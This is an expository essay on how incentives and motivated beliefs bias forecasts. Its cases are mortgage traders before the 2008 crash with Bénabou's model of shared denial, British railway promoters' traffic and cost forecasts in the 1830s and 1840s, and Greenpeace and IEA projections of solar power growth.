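Traders' average income when they bought a home rose from about $246,000 in 2000–2003 to $339,000 in 2004–2006, and some might have spent their bonuses on a house even if they expected its price to fall. But a trader who foresaw the crash should also have expected her bonuses to stop, so she should have bought a cheaper home relative to her income. Cheng and colleagues found that the average ratio of price to income instead rose slightly, from 3.2 to 3.4, much like the analysts' rise from 2.9 to 3.1. This test is rough, because the income figures come from mortgage applications and probably leave out some pay.

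Traders often sold the homes they had bought in the boom within a few years, which makes little sense if they had knowingly accepted a loss so that they could live in the homes or show them off for a long time. The second homes they bought in 2004 and 2005 were also more likely than the analysts' to be condominiums, though they were no farther from the buyers' other homes than the analysts' were, so traders may have bought some of them to rent out.

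Most of the difference between traders' and analysts' sales came from people who had left or lost jobs, which suggests that late market timing was not the main reason for the quick sales. In 2007 and 2008, traders who had left or lost jobs sold about 19 homes a year per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 for analysts in the same position. Among people who stayed in their jobs, the rates were 7 for traders and 6 for analysts. Many traders seem to have expected their high incomes to last.

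Traders could also have bought houses while protecting themselves against a fall in prices, and this is harder to rule out. Cheng and colleagues found little sign of it. Traders borrowed about the same share of the price as the other groups. They were no more likely than analysts to buy in states where lenders can't easily pursue a defaulting borrower's other assets, and they didn't take out significantly more cash by refinancing. The researchers could not see whether traders bet against housing in financial markets, but they argue that such bets were difficult and costly, and that homebuilders' shares follow the price of a particular house only loosely. This makes widespread hedging unlikely, though the traders knew these markets unusually well.

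Fortune's *Even housing bears bought big homes before the crash* raises a more awkward problem, because it reports that people who foresaw the crash bought houses too. John Paulson, a hedge fund manager who bet hundreds of millions of dollars against the housing market, paid $12.8 million for a house in Southampton in 2006. Steve Eisman, another investor who bet on a crash, bought a Park Avenue apartment for nearly $7 million eight months before Lehman Brothers collapsed. He never lived there and later sold it for just over $5 million.

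These examples suggest that, at least among the very rich, optimists may be only slightly more likely to buy a house than people who privately expect a crash. This weakens conclusions about any one trader more than conclusions about the group. If most traders had foreseen the crash, we would have to explain why they bought more than analysts and lawyers who hadn't. Paulson's situation was also unusual, since he stood to make far more from a crash than he could lose on a house.

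The study has a larger gap, which its authors acknowledge. Traders weren't subprime borrowers (people with poor credit), so their own home purchases don't directly show what they thought of subprime loans. Lawsuits have uncovered emails in which people in similar jobs called the securities garbage. A trader could have known that many of the loans were bad, hidden this from buyers, and still sincerely expected house prices across the country to hold up. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, cites evidence that banks' analysts understood fairly well how much the securities would lose if house prices fell, but considered a large fall very unlikely.

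The study also doesn't show why the traders were wrong. Selection might explain it. Someone who expected a crash in 2004 might have left the industry before the 2006 conference, leaving the optimists behind, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that some firms may prefer optimists because they are cheaper to motivate. Perhaps nobody could have identified the bubble from the information available, but that wouldn't explain why traders did worse than people who had less information.

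### How denial spreads among colleagues

Bénabou's paper offers another explanation, a mathematical model in which wishful thinking can spread among colleagues without anyone copying anyone else. The colleagues work on a joint project and all see the same news about it. When the news is bad, each can accept it and stop investing effort, or explain it away and carry on. Someone in denial can stay hopeful until the outcome arrives, but wastes effort on a bad project.

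How tempting this is depends on what the colleagues do. Suppose the project is worth 10 to each person if the news is good, and that 80% of each person's result depends on the others. Someone who has completely explained away bad news looks forward to 10. A realist looks forward only to the results of her colleagues' efforts. In a simplified version of the model, the pleasure of denial is proportional to the difference:

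gain in hope = 10 − 0.8 × (share of colleagues in denial) × (value of carrying on after bad news)

Carrying on does harm in a firm that keeps buying bad mortgages, so suppose its value is −5. If the realist's colleagues accept the news and stop, she expects 0 and would gain 10 from denial. If they all carry on, she expects to lose 4 and would gain 14 from denial. She loses the same amount from her own wasted effort in both cases, so her colleagues' denial makes the truth more painful and her own denial more tempting. Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle.

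Suppose instead that carrying on is still worth 5, as when a bank makes ordinary, safe loans during a mild recession. If everyone else carries on, the realist can expect 4, and the gain from denial falls from 10 to 6. Her colleagues' optimism makes the bad news easier to bear, so she is more willing to face it. Bénabou (2015), in *The Economics of Motivated Beliefs*, calls the overall result "rather perverse", because denial spreads when it does harm but not when it would help.

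If the effect is strong enough, two identical firms can receive the same bad news and respond in opposite ways. In one, everybody faces it because everybody else does, and in the other everybody denies it for the same reason. When people know that they are prone to denial and allow for it, this can happen only if:

chance of bad news × (value if good − value if bad) < dependence on colleagues × loss from carrying on

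With the numbers above, the probability of bad news times 15 must be less than 0.8 × 5 = 4, so the probability must be below about 27%. The model therefore predicts the most denial in firms and fields whose technology usually pays off but occasionally fails disastrously. It also predicts more denial where members can't easily leave because of their specialized skills, company pensions or reputations. Optimism that helps a startup may become dangerous once the company is large enough for its failures to hurt many people.

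Bénabou also predicts that employees will take their attitude to bad news mainly from their managers, because employees can lose their jobs over managers' mistakes. Once employees have committed to a project, they will resent a colleague who raises bad news about it, even if they would all have been better off agreeing beforehand to protect dissenters. Investors who can't sell an asset face similar pressure to ignore bad news. If others keep investing despite the warning signs, the price will eventually fall further, and everyone will have a larger loss to admit.

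If the model is right, a listener should not treat a hundred optimistic employees as a hundred independent witnesses, even if each has looked at the evidence. The same caution applies to critics. Bénabou notes that groups can fall into shared fatalism, and that people who have bet against an asset may come to believe it will fail.

The experiments with sports teams and cash prizes showed that stakes can shape beliefs, and a 1995 experiment by Babcock and colleagues, which Bénabou describes, found that the timing of the stake mattered too. The researchers randomly assigned pairs of people to opposite sides of a lawsuit over a traffic accident. Both people read the same file and predicted the judge's ruling. Their predictions differed widely if they learned their side before reading the file, and much less if they learned it afterwards.

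The evidence that denial spreads is much weaker. Bénabou cites the traders' home purchases, but Cheng and colleagues did not measure whether traders influenced one another. Their results would look much the same if the industry had attracted optimists. Bénabou also says traders were slower than the other groups to sell once prices began falling, but the published tables show that traders sold slightly more often from 2007 to 2009.

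### When people risk their own money

Employees of failed companies have often had a lot of their own money at risk. According to Bénabou, workers at the energy company Enron held an average of 58% of their pension portfolios in its shares. They could have moved the money at almost any time before the company collapsed, but most didn't. Employees of the investment bank Bear Stearns held about 30% of its stock until the last day.

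The traders' home purchases, like founders' investments of their own savings, are better evidence of sincerity than of accuracy. The traders were probably sincere about house prices, had better information than most people and risked their own money, yet lawyers with no connection to the mortgage business did at least as well when buying and selling their homes.

This also limits what regulators can achieve by making promoters keep more of what they sell. Cheng and colleagues warn that changing bankers' pay, for example by giving them more shares they can't sell, may not prevent another crisis if the bankers' beliefs are wrong. In Bénabou's model, giving them such shares could even backfire, because the more people have tied up in something they can't sell, the stronger their reason to deny bad news about it.

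## Railway promoters from the 1830s to today

Britain had two railway booms a decade apart. In both, promoters sought investors' money using figures from engineers and forecasters they had hired. Investors did reasonably well in the first boom and lost heavily in the second, so the accuracy of promoters' claims changed a great deal even though their motives stayed roughly the same.

### How promoters launched a railway

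A few promoters, often including a lawyer, announced a route in a prospectus and recruited a provisional committee of well-known people. Committee members received a generous allotment of shares, which they could often sell at once for a profit. Odlyzko (2010) reports in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* that some members of Parliament and fellows of the Royal Society sold promoters the use of their titles. One prospectus for a line between Manchester and Southampton listed 67 committee members, and another a month later listed 101.

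Promoters also needed Parliament's permission to force landowners to sell their land. They hired an engineer to estimate the cost and a "traffic taker" to estimate the revenue, and paid lawyers to argue the case before committees of both Houses. Rival railways, canal companies and landowners hired experts to argue against them. Investors put down a small deposit, perhaps £2 on a £50 share, and the company called for the rest as construction went on. Many of the people who launched a railway could make money from it even if the railway itself never made a profit.

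The traffic taker sent observers to count the coaches on nearby roads, usually day and night for two weeks. He might assume ten passengers for a four-horse coach and eight for a two-horse coach. He doubled the total, expecting a railway to attract twice as many travellers, and multiplied it by a fare of about two pence a mile. For goods, he assumed only that some existing road freight would switch to rail. The doubling rested on very little evidence. Between Liverpool and Manchester, daily passengers had risen from 450 by coach to at least 1,050 by rail, and the promoters of a line from London to Birmingham chose doubling as a cautious figure in 1832. Parliament approved their line, and other traffic takers copied them.

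### The boom that paid

Railway shares soared in 1835 and 1836, then fell. Investors kept paying for construction through several years of depression and financial panic. By the end of 1843 they had spent about £70 million, at a time when Britain's national income was around £500 million a year. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) calls the episode both wildly speculative and successful. Promoters had promised dividends of 10% to 15%. In early 1843, dividends on 52 established railways were only 4.3% of the money invested, but they rose to 7.3% by July 1847, while long-term government bonds paid about 3%.

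The historian M. C. Reed compared six railways' 1836 forecasts with their 1843 results. Construction cost twice as much as the engineers estimated, but revenue was only 20% below the traffic takers' forecasts. Odlyzko estimates that growth in traffic had brought revenue to within 5% or 10% of the forecasts by 1845. He extrapolated partly from the growth of the whole industry, but he found similar results for two other lines. The engineers and the traffic takers worked for the same promoters on the same projects, yet the traffic takers were far more accurate.

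The promoters were also lucky that their errors partly offset each other. In the first half of 1843, the Edinburgh and Glasgow Railway carried 50% more passengers than its promoters had forecast, but the passengers paid 35% less per mile and travelled 20% less far. Combining these differences gives passenger revenue about a fifth below the forecast. By 1844–45, the line's total revenue was only 7% below forecast.

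### The boom that ruined investors

Investors remembered the first boom as a success, and from 1844 to 1846 Parliament authorized about 8,000 more miles of railway. Companies had opened about half of those miles by 1850. The table compares forecasts with results for Reed's six railways and, more roughly, for the lines of the second boom.

| | 1830s: forecast | 1830s: result in 1843 | 1840s: forecast | 1840s: result around 1850 |
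|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction cost | £5.7 million | £11.6 million | £20,000 a mile | over £30,000 a mile |
| Revenue | £1.05 million a year | £0.84 million a year | about £2,300 a mile a year | at most £1,500 a mile a year |
| Running costs as a share of revenue | 44% | 38% | about 40% | about 50% |
| Annual return on capital | 10.3% | 4.5% | about 7% | about 2.5% at best |

A mile of railway that cost £30,000 to build, earned £1,500 a year and cost £750 a year to run returned 2.5%. Returns were worst on the last lines to win approval. A shareholders' committee of the York and North Midland Railway found that lines authorized before 1845 were earning 7.65% after interest, while those authorized in 1846 were earning 0.07%.

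The engineers were closer this time, but some of their remaining error looks deliberate. Their estimates often left out the locomotives and carriages. People had originally expected the first companies only to lay track for others to run vehicles on, and promoters kept using the old form of estimate long after it stopped making sense. In 1845, one engineer admitted to a parliamentary committee that he had allowed nothing for carriages, which with other equipment would add more than £1 million to an estimate of about £6.4 million. Odlyzko argues that engineers and leading promoters must have known about such omissions, while most investors did not.

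A company that was open about its budget could still look dishonest. The Yarmouth and Norwich Railway told its shareholders that it would raise £150,000 in shares and spend £200,000, borrowing the difference. The line cost almost £240,000, which was 20% over budget, but anyone who mistook the share capital for the budget would have calculated an overrun of 60%.

### A check that investors could have made

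The traffic takers' errors in the 1840s had a different cause. Each forecast covered a single line and usually ignored other lines proposed nearby, so several companies could count the same coach passenger as a future customer. Odlyzko argues that investors could have discovered this from a published book and some arithmetic.

The government taxed coaches according to their routes and the number of passengers they could carry. From the licences for 1834, the statistician George Porter estimated that passengers travelled about 358 million miles a year by coach. Applying the traffic takers' own method to the whole country gives:

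358 million miles × 2 × 2 pence ≈ £6 million a year from passengers

Freight brought in a little over half as much as passengers did, which adds about £3 million. (Porter's figure left out Scotland, but the planned railways also covered only part of the coach network, and Odlyzko treats the two omissions as roughly cancelling out.) A reasonable forecast was therefore about £9 million a year, but the traffic takers' forecasts implied at least £24 million. Investors hoping for 10% dividends needed £30 million or more.

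Actual revenue in 1851 was £14.4 million, so the check would have been wrong too. The traffic takers' method did not allow for economic growth, and the economy grew. Odlyzko acknowledges this but argues that the check would still have shown that something was badly wrong with the forecasts. That seems right, though such a check is much easier to think of after the crash. He found nobody at the time who had carried it out in full.

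Investors had little reason to look, because almost everyone believed that railway traffic had "exceeded the most sanguine expectations". This was true of the number of passengers but not of revenue. Samuel Smiles, a railway company secretary who later became famous for his self-help books, published figures showing that 13 railways had carried 230% of their forecast passengers in 1846, but he didn't mention what those passengers had paid. Many investors therefore treated the traffic takers' 7% as a minimum.

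### Were the investors naive?

Campbell and Turner used extensive records of who bought shares in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* and found that very few buyers could be called naive. Railway insiders invested substantial amounts and did no better than other experienced investors, which is evidence against the idea that insiders knowingly sold worthless shares to the public. Turner adds in *Who Invests during Bubbles* (2012) that the investors were not irrational either.

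The mortgage traders' home purchases showed that experience doesn't guarantee good judgement, so the evidence that investors weren't naive is stronger than the evidence that they were rational. Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, offers a way to reconcile the two accounts. He found that share prices correctly reflected short-term changes in dividends but not longer-term ones, and he considers investors rational given what they expected. Odlyzko objects that they should have expected something else. Investors could have estimated next year's dividend carefully without asking how much the whole country would spend on trains.

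The insiders' investments suggest that many of them believed in their railways, even if they knew that the published costs were too low. They may have expected traffic to make up the difference, as it largely had in the 1830s. The losses did not deter investors for long. A third boom in the 1860s added about as much track as the second, and opaque accounting and looser regulation helped it, according to *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022).

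### What the critics got right

Many critics of the first boom had stakes of their own. Canal and turnpike companies feared for their business, aristocrats for their fox hunting, and universities for their students' morals. But two leading economists outside the threatened industries, John Stuart Mill and John Ramsay McCulloch, also doubted that investors would make money. Mill thought it absurd that two of the big lines running west and south-west from London could both pay, but both were paying very well by the end of 1843. McCulloch doubted that half of the proposed lines would pay a decent dividend for a considerable time, and Odlyzko says that almost all of those built were doing so by 1843. Sceptics were right to distrust the engineers' cost estimates, but the promised returns had been so high that investors could be satisfied with half.

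Both men had mixed records in the second boom. Mill was the first subscriber to a suburban line so unpromising that one railway newspaper suggested adding a branch to Bedlam, the London asylum. McCulloch predicted in 1846 that a large proportion of the new schemes would ruin their backers, and this time he was right. But he had been saying much the same since 1832, so his warning was weak evidence.

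The most prominent critics of the second boom were *The Times*, *The Economist* and James Morrison, a merchant and member of Parliament who may have been the richest man in the world. Railway supporters said that *The Times* was jealous of the advertising money going to friendlier newspapers and too close to London's bankers, who had mostly stayed out of railways. Morrison wanted cheaper fares. Whatever their motives, all three mainly warned that Britain couldn't afford to build so many lines at once. They expected the lines to be profitable when finished, and Morrison worried that profits would be too high. He proposed limiting them to 6% or 7%, which was about what the traffic takers forecast and far more than most new lines would earn.

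These critics were right that investors should hold back, but they gave the wrong reason, and some of their advice would have lost investors money. In November 1845, *The Economist* told shareholders in established railways not to sell. Prices were then 10% to 15% below their peak, and by the end of 1849 they were about 60% below it. Odlyzko has shown that even Charles Mackay, whose book on popular delusions is still the most famous attack on financial manias, ardently supported the railway mania.

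The best warning came from Dionysius Lardner, a popular science writer. In October 1846 he pointed out that lines in service had cost £35,000 a mile, and that companies were now promising to build for less than half that. He predicted a cost of about £30,000 a mile, which was almost exactly right. He also calculated that 9,000 miles of railway would need £27 million a year from the public to pay even 5%, and that passenger numbers would have to rise from 34 million to 153 million. He then stopped discussing the subject, saying he had run out of space.

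People had reasons to ignore Lardner, but investors who judged him by his reputation would have dismissed the most useful article of the boom. He had argued publicly that steamships could not cross the Atlantic, shortly before one did, and he had run off to Paris with another man's wife. He had also supplied one of the promoters' favourite statistics when he announced in 1836 that railways quadrupled the number of travellers.

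Disinterested officials would not necessarily have planned a better network. Odlyzko (2016) thinks central planning in the 1840s would probably have produced an even less efficient one than competition did, because mistaken ideas about traffic and growth were so common.

### Forecasts for modern railways and roads

Despite computers, surveys and a century and a half of experience, later forecasters have not matched the accuracy of the 1830s traffic takers. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2005) compared forecast and actual traffic for 27 railways and 183 roads in 14 countries. Nine out of ten rail forecasts were too high, and the railways carried on average about half as many passengers as predicted. Road traffic was on average about 9% higher than forecast, though half of the road forecasts were more than 20% too high or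 too low.

Road forecasts were therefore scattered but only slightly biased, while rail forecasts were strongly biased upward. Flyvbjerg and colleagues think politics explains much of the difference. Cities compete for national money to build railways, and a high passenger forecast helps them win it. Deliberately slanted forecasts were among the main reasons people gave for errors in rail forecasts, but not in road forecasts.

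Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl made the accusation more directly in an earlier study, *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002). In their sample of 258 projects, rail projects cost about 45% more than estimated and road projects about 20% more, and estimates had not improved in 70 years. The researchers argued that honest forecasters would have learned from their mistakes, so the best explanation was "strategic misrepresentation, that is, lying".

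People don't always learn from their forecasting errors. The football fans in the 2008 season remained optimistic despite weekly results, and a planner may see only a few big projects finished in a whole career. Even if planners are unbiased, choosing projects by their forecasts can produce shortfalls, as Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) showed in *Cost Overruns and Demand Shortfalls*. Suppose ten proposed railways would each carry 100,000 passengers a day, and honest planners overestimate five of them by 50,000 and underestimate the other five by the same amount. If the government builds the five with the highest forecasts, each will carry a third fewer passengers than predicted. But honest errors would have to be enormous to produce a shortfall of half, so selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation for rail.

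Other critics object to the data. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking Fake News in a Post-Truth Era*, argue that the size of an overrun depends heavily on which estimate researchers start from, and that early estimates often describe a different project from the one that gets built. The Yarmouth and Norwich Railway's overrun, for example, was either 20% or 60%, depending on the estimate used. Researchers also studied projects whose records they could obtain, not a random sample. These objections make the exact averages doubtful, but they don't easily explain why passenger forecasts are so much worse for rail than for roads. The most likely explanation is a mixture of all three links between motive and error, in proportions that nobody has measured.

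### Correcting forecasts with past errors

Flyvbjerg's proposed remedy, reference-class forecasting, can be used without settling that dispute. A forecaster finds out how far the estimates for similar finished projects were wrong and adjusts the new estimate by a similar amount. The idea comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. It is a more formal version of adding two years to a founder's launch date. Lardner did much the same when he estimated the cost of new railways from the cost of old ones.

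In 2004, consultants applied the method to a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had estimated a cost of £320 million, including an allowance for surprises. The record of earlier projects suggested that the city would need about £400 million for an 80% chance of staying within budget. Edinburgh later changed its plans and opened a shortened route in 2014 for £776 million, against a budget of £545 million. The changes rule out a direct comparison, but nothing in the case suggests that the £400 million figure was too pessimistic. *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) provides better evidence, from the records of real projects. The method predicted both cost and duration better than the standard techniques tested alongside it.

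Corrections can fail if people adjust their estimates in response. Promoters who expect officials to add 50% may submit a lower figure, like the advisers who exaggerated more once their listeners had been warned. The transport researcher David Levinson, however, told Odlyzko that engineers often double their first estimate, and that their bosses sometimes double it again.

The method also assumes that the next project will go wrong in the same way as the last ones. An investor who used it in 1846 would have doubled the engineers' cost estimates but left the traffic takers' forecasts almost unchanged, because those forecasts had recently been so accurate. The record of the 1830s would not have shown that companies were now counting the same passengers several times. Even so, doubling the costs would have cut the promised return from 7% to 3.5%, barely more than government bonds paid.

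## Solar power: campaigners, industry and the International Energy Agency

Rail planners overestimated passenger numbers, but nearly everyone who forecast the growth of solar power after 2000 underestimated it. People often cite solar as a case in which campaigners, Greenpeace, forecast better than a neutral official body, the International Energy Agency (IEA). Greenpeace's *Energy [R]evolution* reports describe how the world could give up fossil fuels and nuclear power. The IEA advises governments and publishes the *World Energy Outlook* every year.

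The claim spread in 2015, when Meister Consultants Group compared old projections of solar and wind power with what countries had built. According to Renew Economy's *Renewable energy boom underestimated by nearly all*, only the most aggressive projections, such as Greenpeace's, had come close. The Christian Science Monitor's *Is 100 percent renewable energy possible by 2050* then used this record to support Greenpeace's argument that renewables could supply all the world's energy.

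### The projections and the outcome

The table gives the world's total solar panel capacity in gigawatts (GW). A large nuclear reactor has a capacity of about one gigawatt, but solar panels of the same capacity produce much less electricity over a year because of nights and clouds.

| Projection and year of publication | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2000 | – | 18 | – | – |
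| IEA reference scenario, 2009 | – | about 80 | – | 184 |
| Greenpeace basic scenario, 2010 | 98 | 335 | – | 1,036 |
| Greenpeace advanced scenario, 2010 | 108 | 439 | – | 1,330 |
| Greenpeace advanced scenario, 2015 | – | – | 2,000 | 3,725 |
| IEA stated policies scenario, 2022 | – | – | 1,491 | 3,020 |
| **Built** | 231 | 780 | 2,974 | – |

The 2010 Greenpeace figures come from Teske, Pregger and colleagues (2011), in *Energy [R]evolution 2010*. The actual figures come from *Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2026* (2026) by IEA PVPS, a research programme that the Agency hosts but does not control. The two most recent projections measure what plants can feed into the grid, which is less than the panels' rated power, so it is fairer to compare them with the 2,397 GW of solar capacity that the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA, 2026) counts for 2025.

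Greenpeace came much closer than the Agency, but its figures were still far too low. Actual capacity in 2020 was nearly ten times the Agency's 2009 projection and 1.8 times the figure in Greenpeace's advanced scenario. By the end of 2025, the world had more solar capacity than Greenpeace's basic scenario projected for 2050. The total had passed 3,000 GW by April 2026 (de l'Epine, 2026).

Greenpeace's error for 2020 came mostly from its starting point. Its advanced scenario put solar capacity at 21 GW at the end of 2010, when the real figure was 41 GW, and projected 21-fold growth over the decade. Capacity actually grew 19-fold, so Greenpeace got the growth rate almost right. For the 2020s, however, it expected growth to slow to about 12% a year, and growth has so far averaged about 31%.

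The solar industry had a financial stake in high forecasts, but it also underestimated its own market. The European Photovoltaic Industry Association (EPIA), now called SolarPower Europe, wrote a series of reports with Greenpeace. *Solar Generation 6* compares the predictions in earlier editions with the market's actual size each year. One edition's predictions were slightly too high for 2006 and 2007, but all five predictions for 2009 were too low, ranging from 2.2 to 5.2 GW when the market was 7.2 GW. The sixth edition's forecast for 2010 was 13.6 GW, and the world installed about 17 GW.

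We can't use these reports to separate the effect of commitment to a cause from the effect of financial interest, because Greenpeace wrote one series with the solar industry and commissioned the *Energy [R]evolution* scenarios with the European Renewable Energy Council, an industry body.

The Agency's critics have sometimes exaggerated its errors. Energy Bulletin reports that the world installed 18 GW of panels in 2007 alone, matching the total the Agency had predicted for 2020. Energy Monitor attributes the same claim to Sven Teske, the lead author of Greenpeace's scenarios. But EPIA's own table gives 2.4 GW for 2007. Total capacity passed 18 GW in about 2009, still eleven years earlier than the Agency had predicted.

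### Why the Agency's figures were too low

The Agency's explanation is that governments changed their policies. Its main scenarios include only policies that governments have adopted or announced, and its *World Energy Outlook 2020* points out that China greatly strengthened its support for solar power after 2007. China now has almost half of the world's panels, but the rest of the world had about 1,510 GW at the end of 2025, eight times what the 2009 scenario expected for the whole world in 2030. Part of this growth also results from Chinese policy, because Chinese factories made panels cheaper everywhere, but a model of the energy system should be able to allow for falling prices.

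The Agency's cost assumptions were also too high. pv magazine (2015) reports that the Energy Watch Group, a network of scientists and parliamentarians, compared them with market prices and found that solar power already cost as little in 2015 as the Agency assumed it would between 2025 and 2040. The group favours renewable energy, but its motive matters little here because anyone can check a claim about current prices. Later policy changes don't explain the error, because the figures were already out of date when the Agency published them.

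The assumption about growth caused the most visible errors. Koomey, in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, describes how the Agency raised its starting point each year to match the latest installations, then assumed that annual installations would stay at about that level. In 2018 the Agency projected that annual installations would fall steadily until 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). They instead rose from 109 GW that year to 698 GW in 2025.

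Assumptions about cost and growth can reinforce each other. Solar panels follow an experience curve: their price falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Suppose the world has 100 GW of panels and adds 20 GW every year. The first doubling takes 5 years, the next takes 10 and the one after that takes 20, so prices fall more and more slowly. If the total instead grows by 30% a year, it doubles about every 2.6 years and prices keep falling at a steady rate. A modeller who assumes flat annual installations will therefore project that panels stay expensive, which seems to justify the assumption. Energi og Klima's *Why IEA still misses out on the solar expansion* reports something similar in the Agency's work, where costs stayed high despite a high assumed learning rate.

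### Scenarios and forecasts

The Agency says that none of the scenarios in its *Outlook* is a forecast. A scenario describes what would happen under certain conditions, such as governments keeping their current policies, rather than what someone expects to happen. If those conditions don't hold, a gap between the scenario's numbers and the actual outcome doesn't show that the scenario was wrong.

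The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't justify the Agency's figures. The costs it assumed were already out of date when it used them. The Agency does call its medium-term reports forecasts, and Carbon Brief found that it also predicted flat growth in renewables in those from 2013 to 2016. It kept raising these forecasts afterwards. In *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after 'largest ever' revision*, Gabbatiss (2022) calculated the 76% increase from the Agency's own numbers, although the Agency attributed part of the latest revision to new policies.

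Greenpeace's projections were also scenarios. Teske and colleagues produced them by "backcasting", or working backwards from a goal. They began with a limit on carbon dioxide emissions in 2050 and a ban on nuclear power, then looked for an energy system that satisfied both. For the advanced scenario, they set a stricter limit and raised the growth rates of solar and wind power to help meet it. In a joint report, Greenpeace and the solar industry likewise described what solar power could achieve "given the right market conditions" (EPIA/Greenpeace, 2007).

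If this excuses the Agency for being wrong, Greenpeace can't take credit for being closer, because its conditions didn't hold either. Its advanced scenario assumed, for example, that coal plants would close after 20 years instead of 40, which governments have not required. Solar panels spread faster than Greenpeace projected, without much of the policy it thought they needed. Governments and investors use both sets of figures as guides to the future, so it is fairest to judge both as forecasts.

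We should also compare scenarios of the same kind. The usual comparison is between Greenpeace's most ambitious scenario and one of the Agency's least ambitious. The Agency also published a roadmap for solar panels at around the same time, with 210 GW in 2020 and 3,155 GW in 2050. The 2050 figure lies between Greenpeace's two figures for that year, though the 2020 figure is less than half that in Greenpeace's advanced scenario. In 2014 an Agency study projected 4,600 GW by 2050. Greenpeace welcomed this in *Solar power could supply more than half of global electricity capacity* as the same result it had published two years earlier.

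### Greenpeace's other predictions

A reader in 2010 did not know that solar panels would be the great success among renewable technologies, so she would have wanted to know how reliable Greenpeace's projections were in general. The next table compares its 2010 projections for 2020 with what the world had built by the end of 2025, which gives each technology five extra years to reach the projected level.

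| Technology | Basic scenario for 2020 (GW) | Advanced scenario for 2020 (GW) | Built by the end of 2025 (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 335 | 439 | 2,974 |
| Wind | 878 | 1,140 | 1,291 |
| Concentrated solar power | 105 | 225 | under 10 |
| Geothermal electricity | 36 | 57 | 15.6 |
| Wave and tidal power | 29 | 58 | 0.5 |

Greenpeace's projection for wind was close. Its basic scenario implies about 1,230 GW in 2025 if we assume steady growth between its figures for 2020 and 2030, and the real total was slightly higher. But its projections for the last three technologies were far too high. Concentrated solar power uses mirrors to heat a fluid, which drives a turbine. In the advanced scenario, it generates more electricity than solar panels by 2020 and 40% more by 2030, but solar panels became the larger source.

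The two errors roughly cancelled out. If growth was steady between 2020 and 2030, the advanced scenario implies that panels and mirrors together would generate about 2,150 terawatt-hours in 2024. The actual figure was 2,106, according to PV Tech's *IRENA* (2026). The forecasts for the Edinburgh and Glasgow Railway had similarly offsetting errors, since it had more passengers but lower fares than its promoters expected.

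Greenpeace was also less accurate than the Agency on energy demand. In its advanced scenario, it expected greater efficiency to limit electricity use to about 30,900 terawatt-hours in 2030, but IEA PVPS's latest estimate is already 30,844. The Agency's reference scenario implies about 30,600 for 2025, which is very close. Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland reviewed every *Outlook* from 1993 to 2022. In a pv magazine column on the review, they strongly criticize the Agency's treatment of solar power but judge its projections of total energy demand largely accurate.

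Claims about nuclear power are harder to score. Greenpeace assumed a phase-out by 2050 because it opposed nuclear power, and the world has not moved towards one. The IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* describes a "comeback of nuclear energy". But the Agency had earlier expected too much of nuclear power, according to Teske's review of two decades of *Outlooks* for the University of Technology Sydney.

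Meister's comparison covered only solar panels and wind, which both grew quickly. The highest forecast will usually be the most accurate for such technologies, just as the lowest would be for wave power. Even so, Motherboard noted that Greenpeace had significantly underestimated solar power.

### Later forecasts

Greenpeace's 2015 projection is a better test because it came after the comparison that made Greenpeace's reputation. Its figure for 2025 was about 17% below IRENA's count. The Agency's stated policies scenario of 2022 was 38% too low for the same year, even though it looked only three years ahead. This makes it less likely that Greenpeace's success with solar panels was a single lucky guess.

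Other enthusiasts have overshot. A 2017 scenario from LUT University put solar capacity in 2025 at 3,513 GW, about 18% too high, though this was a smaller error than the Agency's. The university's 2019 scenario put capacity at almost 13,000 GW by 2030. To reach that, the world would have to add about 2,000 GW a year from 2026, nearly three times the record set in 2025.

Current forecasts are far below that pace. *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) reports that the Agency expects 3,600 GW of new panels between 2026 and 2031, so it again expects annual installations to stay near their current level. *"Reality keeps surprising the IEA" when it comes to global solar growth* (Hannam, 2026) points to a new book about the Agency's long history of such errors. This time, though, the industry is cautious too. SolarPower Europe's medium scenario has installations falling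 from 664 GW in 2025 to 612 GW in 2026 (TaiyangNews, *Global Solar PV Installs Hit 664 GW In 2025; 8% Drop Ahead*). The association would normally want investors to expect growth, so its forecast of a decline deserves some weight.

Extending past growth doesn't predict solar power well either. *How predictable is technological progress* (2015) notes that solar energy grew by 42.5% a year from 1983 to 2013, and that at this rate it would reach 20% of the world's energy use in 2027. Existing panels can supply only about a tenth of the world's electricity, and electricity is only part of its energy use. Applying the same growth rate to the 41 GW of 2010 gives about 1,400 GW in 2020, which is too high by about the same factor as Greenpeace's advanced scenario was too low.

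Commercial forecasters are a useful comparison group because they have no cause to promote and sell their forecasts to investors who want accurate ones. In 2019, according to PV Tech, BloombergNEF predicted that the world would install 124 to 157 GW of solar panels in 2021. The actual figure was 173 GW. The company acknowledged that its forecasts had almost always been either close or too low. A forecaster with no obvious stake therefore also underestimated solar installations, though by less than the Agency did.

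### Was the Agency neutral?

Governments founded the Agency in 1974, after an oil crisis, to coordinate their responses to energy emergencies. It had good reason to concentrate on fossil fuels, but no obvious reason to want solar power to fail, since oil-importing countries would benefit from an alternative. Its members, listed on the IEA's *Technology* (2026) page, have opposing interests. Norway, Canada and Australia export fossil fuels, while Germany and Japan were early supporters of solar power. China, which installs more panels than the rest of the world combined, is only an associate.

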